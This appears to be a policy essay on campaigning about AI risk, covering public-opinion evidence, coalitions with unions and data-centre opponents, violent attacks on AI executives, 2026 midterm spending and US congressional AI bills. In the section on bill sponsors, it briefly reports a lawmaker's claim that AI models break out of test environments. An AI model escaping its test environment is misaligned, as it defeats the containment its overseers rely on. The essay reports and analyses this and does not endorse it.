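Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks campaigners should say what they believe about AI's dangers "loudly and often". In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners will treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats the threat as obvious. He bases this on his own conversations, not on an experiment.

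ControlAI has tried this approach on British politicians. Its report *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) says the group first explained the problem and asked for support for a public statement, and only later pressed for a ban on superintelligence. An earlier report, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, says a third of the lawmakers the group met signed the statement, although people had warned that none would sign one so strongly worded.

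The main objection is that extinction came last in both the American MaxDiff test and the British trial of willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* adds that concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, citing a Seismic Foundation report. But Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same report and say that concern held steady at around 60 percent, so the decline is doubtful. Both figures predate the warnings of September 2026.

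ControlAI's results suggest that a message can fail with the public and still work with lawmakers. By 5 May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed after more than 160 meetings, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026). Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 members of the House of Commons, or 7 percent, had signed.

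Signing a statement is much easier for a politician than passing a law. Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI drafted, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law. Lawmakers also want to know whether voters care. In the discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a PauseAI volunteer in Australia recalled a politician's aide claiming that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. So even a campaign that persuades politicians directly may need public support.

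Plain speaking also tempts campaigners to overstate their case. At its London march in February, PauseAI (2026) quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that most experts put the chance of extinction at 10 to 50 percent if companies build superintelligence. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave 5 percent. The survey question didn't assume that anyone would build superintelligence, so Russell could still be right, but a hostile journalist could easily find the lower number.

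### Joining movements against corporate power

Other campaigners want to ally with people who are already angry at AI companies. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". He thinks worries about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres share one cause, a small group of investors and executives who answer to nobody. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but wants to take "side roads" through these other worries, because he thinks campaigning directly on extinction has failed.

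Jasmine Sun lists possible allies in 80,000 Hours' *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026). They include labour unions, environmental groups opposed to data centres, social conservatives who dislike chatbot companions, and people who want states to be free to pass their own AI laws. These groups mostly don't see AI as a uniquely dangerous technology, but they could still support some of the same rules. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that concern about wealth and power held by a tiny elite leads to policy goals similar to those of people who fear extinction.

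The London march was a small trial of this idea. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that focuses on present harms and wants citizens' assemblies to make binding decisions about AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes an illustrator who had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything", and a computing graduate who worried about human extinction. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the march a great success and says the two groups turned out in equal numbers. But people can march together against AI without agreeing on a law. A ban on training models more powerful than today's would leave existing image generators on sale, so the illustrator would gain little.

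In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht argues against building any popular movement for AI safety, because supporters commit to specific demands and feel betrayed when leaders change them, whereas useful safety policy has to change as the technology does. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be demanding something unworkable. Road safety campaigners can cite the number of deaths when they move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction is falling. Leicht expects easier causes, such as general hostility to technology companies, to take over.

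PauseAI's experience gives some support to this fear. In the discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, one of PauseAI's Australian organisers estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The organiser said the group handles this by always bringing conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction.

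Skilled politicians or companies could also capture a movement. In the same discussion, one participant cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created to protect the public from railroad companies but which the railroads may have used to suppress competition. AI companies might likewise set up a sham safety body that stops their rivals' research and permits their own. Another participant replied that even this would mean less of a race than no regulation. That is true, but it would also make the remaining companies richer and harder to regulate later.

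McCoy replies to Leicht that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will shape them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* proposes that the public make the issue impossible to ignore while experts write the rules. The details could then change without a fight in the movement, provided its members trust the experts. Leicht prefers separate, narrow organisations for groups such as young people, workers and artists, which would be harder to capture. The two plans have more in common than the disagreement suggests, since both would mobilise people around concerns other than extinction.

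### Whether one worry produces support for other rules

Campaigners who begin with jobs, children or corporate power all assume that concern about one harm will produce support for rules against another. Annenberg's two surveys seem to test this assumption. Between spring and summer, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, but the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

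This is at most weak evidence against the assumption, because about two-thirds of people already wanted more regulation in the spring. If the new opponents of data centres were typical, only about 4 in every 12 of them didn't already want it. Even if all 4 had changed their minds, support would have risen by just 4 points, and chance alone could produce a change of that size between the two surveys. The result is therefore consistent with nearly all of these people having changed their minds over data centres, or none of them.

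*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which survey answers help to predict which others. Awareness of AI was not directly linked to support for legal requirements. Support was much more closely tied to whether people thought existing policy went far enough. This method can't prove causation, but the results suggest that a campaign has to convince people both that AI is dangerous and that current rules are inadequate.

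Menon and Zhang found experimentally that warnings of job losses made Americans more worried about unemployment but no more supportive of policies to address it. If these warnings don't raise support even for policies on jobs, they are unlikely to raise support for testing whether AI can design a virus.

Researchers could directly test the plan to start with children. They could show some people a story about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, show others an unrelated story, and ask both groups whether they support age limits, audits of chatbots, and tests of AI's ability to build weapons. If the story raised support only for age limits, that would be evidence against the plan.

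### What each grievance would achieve

People angry about one harm may support a rule that does not make a catastrophe less likely. Nobody has measured the effects in this table, so the last column is based on reasoning about how each rule would work.

| Grievance | Rule demanded | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | A tax on automation or a wage guarantee | Small. A tax might slow the adoption of AI, but a wage guarantee would leave its development alone. |
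| Electricity bills | A moratorium on building data centres | Small unless many places join in, because companies can build elsewhere. |
| Harm to children | Rules for chatbots | None from age limits. Some from compulsory testing, if it covers dangerous abilities. |
| Corporate power | Liability or independent testing | Potentially large, if testers can examine unreleased models and a regulator can stop them. |

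A wage guarantee could even weaken the coalition. A truck driver with a secure income has less reason to oppose self-driving trucks, and may stop paying attention to AI. In jasmi.news, Sun argues that only a "grand bargain" that shares AI's gains can end the conflict peacefully. Such a bargain might be fair and popular, but it would remove some of the anger that McCoy and Sherman hope to direct towards safety.

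A moratorium has the opposite weakness, because it restricts AI but may do so in the wrong place. Sun's friends in the industry complain that local bans send construction to other countries, and she thinks they are probably right. If companies keep their promise to protect households from the costs, campaigners could also lose the allies who care only about bills.

A chatbot law that requires tests before public release would miss a model that a company uses only internally, perhaps to help design its successor. Leicht points out that keeping advanced models inside the laboratories could look like a victory for safety but make matters worse. A chatbot law would do more to prevent catastrophe if it covered internal use and tested for abilities such as hacking, but parents have no particular reason to ask for either.

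Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, which encourages them to be careful. It works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose that a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. On average, the risk costs society $1 trillion but costs the company only $10 billion, which is 1 percent of its value. Liability also fails if everyone dies, because nobody is left to sue. Independent testing suits such dangers better because it happens beforehand.

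Anger at corporate power can also lead to rules that do nothing for safety. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders both proposed in June that the American public own stakes in AI companies. This would spread the profits more fairly, but it would give voters a reason to want the companies to grow faster. Breaking up the largest companies would reduce their power but might leave more companies racing each other.

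### Hidden motives and party lines

A campaign may look dishonest if it talks about children while its organisers mainly fear extinction. Campaigners can honestly lead with children if they care about them and the proposed law would protect them, but it would be deceptive to collect signatures for safer chatbots and then tell lawmakers that the signers want to ban superintelligence. Secrecy would be hard to maintain anyway, since Trippenbach and colleagues have published their plan.

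Leicht worries more about astroturfing, the practice of making a funded campaign look like a spontaneous one. In 2025, 99 senators voted to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks they did so partly because they believed public opposition to the ban was genuine. If opponents can trace later protests to AI safety donors, politicians may dismiss real public concern as well. Opponents can already cite safety groups' payments to video creators. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that creators help to close a "massive awareness gap". Disclosing who paid would weaken the charge of astroturfing, but probably not end it.

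Some grievances are also more partisan than others. The figures below show the share of Annenberg respondents who said AI would have a negative effect on each area over ten years. The question about utility costs comes from the spring survey, and the others come from the summer survey.

| Area | All | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 74% | 65% | 9 points |
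| Children's safety online | 61% | 66% | 57% | 9 points |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
| Environment | 48% | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Household utility costs | 38% | 45% | 31% | 14 points |

Children's safety does well in this table, as Trippenbach and colleagues would expect. Privacy does even better overall, yet none of the campaigners discussed here puts it first. The environment was the most mobilising subject in the British trial but has the widest gap in this table, so a campaign built on it could draw large protests and still fail in a legislature that needs votes from both parties. The gap on inequality in the ABC poll was even wider, which is a problem for anyone who wants to campaign against billionaires on the grounds of inequality.

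Democrats and Republicans can also disagree about who should make the rules. In its spring survey, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled each of eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap is large, though it was the smallest of the eight. People who agree that there is too little regulation may still oppose a particular law because the other party wrote it.

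### Anger that turns violent

In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, and Transformer reports that officers found a list of other AI executives' addresses in his bag. He had written about extinction and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Within two days, police arrested two more people over shots fired at Altman's house. They had no reported connection to the first man, and police released them while the investigation continued.

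The anger extends beyond people who fear extinction. Earlier that month, according to jasmi.news, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a councilman in Indiana who had approved a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". The suspect in the petrol bomb attack combined both kinds of complaint, writing that AI executives were "gambling with your future" and "almost nothing like you". A campaign that avoided the subject of extinction could therefore still attract violent supporters.

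Sun thinks people turn to violence partly because they have no other way to influence what happens. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she compares them with American factory workers of the twentieth century, whose unions negotiated over new machines and won higher wages in return. Most office workers have no union. Transformer argues that political organising gives people a better outlet, and notes that decades of climate activism haven't produced the violence one might expect. The argument is plausible, but climate activism is only one comparison, and a movement also spreads its message to more people, a few of whom may be dangerous.

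Campaigners have more control over their own language. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn down" the laboratories. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the laboratories down. Sun doesn't blame safety campaigners for the attacks, but thinks they should have expected inflammatory language to have consequences. Still, Jacob Coxon's warning in September that companies were gambling with people's lives reached a very large audience, and almost everyone who hears such a warning remains peaceful.

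An attack can damage groups that had nothing to do with it. Leicht cites research on protest movements that found radicals can help moderates, but only when the public can tell the two apart. Few people know the difference between PauseAI, the Center for AI Safety and a researcher who tests models for a living, and some of these groups share donors. A politician who opposes a testing law could blame all of them for one man's petrol bomb.

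## Coalitions, elections and bills in 2026

Groups with very different complaints about AI took the same side in American politics in 2026, mostly to oppose new data centres and attempts in Congress to override state AI laws. They agreed less on what a national law should do. Candidates mostly talked about jobs, household bills and children, while the main AI bills now in Congress are about catastrophe.

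### What the groups wanted

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the people active in AI politics into six factions. The "AI populists", who include teachers' unions and Democratic donors, think the problem is who controls AI. The "MAGA populists" are Trump supporters who distrust big technology companies. The AI safety faction thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic. The two populist factions therefore lean towards the distributional frame, and the safety faction leans towards the catastrophic one.

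These factions overlap with the possible allies that Jasmine Sun listed:

| Group | What it wanted | What it did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | Protection for workers and less power for AI companies | Paid for campaigns against particular candidates and opposed a federal freeze on state laws |
| Social conservatives and MAGA populists | Limits on big technology companies | Voted against data centres |
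| Environmentalists | Fewer data centres, or cleaner ones | Opposed local projects |
| Defenders of state law | Freedom for each state to write its own AI rules | Resisted federal bills that would override them |
| Safety organisations | Binding rules for the most advanced AI | Spent money on candidates of both parties |

Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, writes that the backlash against AI creates "strange bedfellows". Sanders is a socialist, and Bannon was Donald Trump's chief strategist.

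The best example of these groups acting together is their defence of state AI laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on such laws. Republican governors, attorneys general of both parties, child-safety groups, unions and AI safety organisations all objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, then abandoned it within 24 hours, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports.

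People with different concerns about AI could easily unite to defend states' power to regulate it because nobody had to give anything up. A parent who wanted age limits for chatbots and a researcher who wanted tests for dangerous models could each hope that some state would pass the law they wanted, and the moratorium would have blocked both laws.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a freeze. According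 to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos had persuaded her to support the bill.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper (2026), and Tech Times names unions and consumer advocates among the draft's critics. Someone who mainly feared catastrophe could reasonably have accepted the deal, because few states were likely to audit these companies as thoroughly. Unions had less reason to accept it, since audits for catastrophic risk don't protect jobs.

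By early December, the opponents had got what they wanted, as none of the three main bills on advanced AI before Congress would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The groups' resistance may have helped, but Democrats had also just won control of Congress and had less need to compromise with Republicans who wanted a freeze.

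### What candidates campaigned on

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. The next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 of the 100 Senate seats and as many as 261 of the 435 House seats.

According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Much the same subjects come up in focus groups and did well in message tests. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate seat after calling her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline".

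Even donors who fear catastrophe seem to have thought other subjects would win more votes. The largest safety network, Public First, paid for its campaigns through a group called Jobs and Democracy, which supported Democrats, and one called Defending Our Values, which supported Republicans.

Before the election, voters had little reason to think that either party had the answer on AI. Urwin (2026) wrote in March, in *AI Is Shaping Up to Be America's Next Political Fault Line*, that neither did. Trust on the issue mostly followed party loyalty, including when Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. The Democratic landslide doesn't show that Republican voters have come to trust Democrats on AI.

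### Where the campaign money went

Much of the money came through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. Industry groups that oppose strict regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups usually labelled "pro-safety" spent $44.4 million.

The main industry network, Leading the Future, got $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together. It finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* had reported $20 million earlier in the year. The election was therefore partly a contest between AI companies,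 or at least between their leaders.

The "pro-safety" label also combines both frames. It covers Public First, whose donors fear catastrophe, and two populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which object to the industry's power. The $44.4 million therefore doesn't measure how much donors spent out of fear of extinction.

Leading the Future lost all three competitive races that Gage lists, and most of its winning candidates ran in safe seats. Public First did better, but its results depended heavily on party. The table counts the candidates Gage names, except those the industry backed in safe seats. It also includes Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that backed Republicans.

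| Source of support | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Safety network (Public First) | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Industry groups | 1 of 1 | 0 of 6 |

Candidates' party predicts these results almost perfectly, and their position on AI adds very little to the prediction. In one Florida district, the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, backed by the industry network, beat the Republican, Scott Singer, backed by the safety network. If voters had mainly been punishing candidates for taking the AI industry's money, Moskowitz should have struggled.

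The populist groups have the most impressive record. Gage reports that all 11 candidates they targeted lost, but that counts Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, twice because he is on both groups' lists. Nine of the ten people they targeted were Republicans. If each of the nine had a 90 percent chance of losing whatever the groups did, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 39 percent of the time. The real chance would be higher, because results usually shift together across races when one party does very well.

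The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, so a good year for Democrats can't explain his loss. His defeat is better evidence that the campaign against him worked, but it is one race, and he could have lost for local reasons.

Gage similarly warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Politicians may be less careful to separate the two. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less after its losses, which could affect how they vote even if the money never made much difference.

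### Whether AI decided votes

Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

An NBC exit poll seems to support The Information's account. According to Gage, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is surprisingly high, given that only 6 percent of voters in The Argument's poll in May and June put AI among their top two issues.

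AI probably mattered more to people by November, after Jacob Coxon's warning and months of argument over data centres. But the two questions also measure different things. A voter could tell NBC that AI, prices, health care and immigration were all major factors, but could name only two issues in The Argument's poll. NBC also asked about AI and data centres together, so we can't tell how many people were thinking of their electricity bills.

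A factor in someone's vote doesn't necessarily change it. A lifelong Democrat who was angry about AI may sincerely have called the issue crucial, but would have voted for the Democrat anyway. AI decided a vote only if the person would otherwise have chosen another candidate or stayed at home, and the exit poll didn't measure this.

AI may also have influenced votes through other issues. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think it touched on concerns that did decide votes, such as the economy, corruption and a sense that the government serves the wealthy. If so, AI helped Democrats mainly as an example of unfairness. This is a plausible interpretation by journalists, but nobody has measured the effect.

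The ballot measures are much better evidence of what voters think, because people voted on the issue and not on a candidate with many other positions. Voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, including almost 20 in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Gage sees this as the fight in which left-wing and right-wing populists were on the same side.

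Even so, such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already well organised, so 40 out of 41 overstates how likely a randomly chosen town would be to vote the same way. The votes were also about buildings, and Annenberg found that many people who oppose a data centre nearby like using AI. A vote against a data centre is weak evidence of what voters think about superintelligence.

Polls show that most people want guardrails on AI, but Trahan goes beyond the evidence when she argues, in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), that voters backed them in the midterms. A vote for a Democrat could equally have been a vote against Trump or high prices.

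Researchers could test whether campaigning on AI won votes by comparing candidates of the same party in similar districts who did and didn't campaign on it. This comparison could mislead, because candidates choose to talk about AI where they expect it to help. Randomly choosing which voters receive an advertisement about AI would avoid that problem, but would test only that advertisement.

At least one Republican in a conservative state has supported AI regulation against White House opposition and still won an election. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, proposed a bill on advanced AI that the White House called "unfixable", and it failed in the state senate. He then unseated a state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), though he may have won for other reasons.

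### Four proposals in Congress

Congress had been working on AI for months before the election. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Coxon's warning had added to the pressure by then. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were asking for a vote on their joint AI bill. Ten days later, Nix (2026) found little agreement among lawmakers on what to do, in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*.

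Four proposals stand out, and each answers a somewhat different fear:

| Proposal | Main concern | Main measures | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Companies hide dangers or fail to look for them | Safety reports, reports of incidents and outside audits | Original bill introduced in July, since revised by Trahan |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Companies release dangerous models | Government approval before release | Announced on 3 December |
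| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | AI becomes dangerous during development, or improves too fast to control | Government testers inside companies, binding standards, liability and possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft released on 2 December |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Representative Greg Casar) | Anyone builds superintelligence at all | A permanent ban, a pause on advanced development and a new government department | Unveiled on 23 September |

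None of these bills is law. FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider FRONTIER the least prescriptive because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original version, summarised by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), would fine companies up to $1 million per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, which would hurt a small company but not one worth hundreds of billions.

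MONITOR would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it would rely on independent organisations to check the companies' work. SAFE would have government evaluators test models both before release and before internal use, which a chatbot law could miss.

SAFE also goes furthest on the speed of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. Similarly, Casar wants Congress to outright ban AI that builds better AI.

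The superintelligence ban would prevent the most harm if it worked, but it is the hardest to define. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the bill would create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry and would prohibit systems with certain "precursor" traits. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that this would criminalise AI that people already use. A ban needs a list of such traits, because waiting until a system is clearly superintelligent would defeat the purpose, but a broad list turns ordinary users against the ban.

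The main measures in these proposals would do little directly for a worker who loses a job or a family with a high electricity bill. Trahan began working on her bill well before the election and cited a model's hacking abilities, and Beyer cites recent AI incidents and experts' warnings. These concerns seem to explain the content of the bills better than voters' worries about jobs do. That weakens the bills as evidence for Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy, even though politicians campaigned on everyday harms and then proposed rules against catastrophe. Voters contributed by electing a Congress more likely to pass the bills.

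### Sponsors who argue from both sides

Several sponsors worry about both unfairness and catastrophe but often address them in separate bills. Irwin and colleagues report that in August Casar and Jacobs proposed a tax programme to protect workers from AI. Casar then backed the superintelligence ban, and Jacobs backed the SAFE AI Act. Sanders had earlier argued for his data centre moratorium on grounds of fairness.

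Sponsors who combine the two concerns in one argument tend to focus on who holds the companies to account. In the announcement *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself" and complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. People who resent billionaires and people who fear rogue machines could both agree with her.

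Schiff made a similar case five days after Coxon's post. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he wrote that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years". He also warned of disruption to the economy and everyday life, and said Congress had failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. His point about social media is close to the institutional explanation of public opinion, in which people judge a new technology by what happened with the last one. Gizmodo quoted a sponsor of the June draft who likewise promised both to protect workers and to hold the makers of the most powerful systems to account.

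Republican sponsors used different language. Obernolte said that the original FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk", give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Maloy of Utah said that companies should show "they've done their homework" and that states should be free to set their own safeguards. Neither complained about who would get rich from AI. Since the parties are more divided over inequality than over extinction, arguments about catastrophe and states' rights may be more helpful to a bill that needs Republican votes, even if arguments about unfairness bring more Democrats to the polls.

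### What stands in the way

The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed. Hashim expects a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027.

The Democrats can't do this alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so with 56 seats they would need four Republicans. If they also held 261 House seats, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a presidential veto. SAFE has one Republican sponsor so far. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, though she says they are still talking.

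The Democrats are also divided. Irwin and colleagues describe progressives who favour moratoriums and worker protections, business-friendly members who prefer milder versions, others who want to start with disclosure rules and protections for children, and a group aligned with AI safety organisations. One party insider told them, "It's just various tribes warring in the dark." A majority that includes all these groups could spend its first months arguing over which AI problem to tackle.

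Safety donors may want weaker rules than safety campaigners do. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic is also the largest donor to the Public First network, so politicians the network helped elect may hear different accounts of what safety requires from Anthropic and from safety campaigners.

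Trump would still have to sign any bill, unless Congress overrode his veto. He has called warnings about AI a hoax, but his administration has moved towards regulation. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House gave developers of the most advanced AI until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also report that MONITOR would in effect turn the administration's current approach to releases into law.

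Even if SAFE became law as early as March 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months later, in September 2028. The Commerce Secretary would, however, gain emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost immediately.
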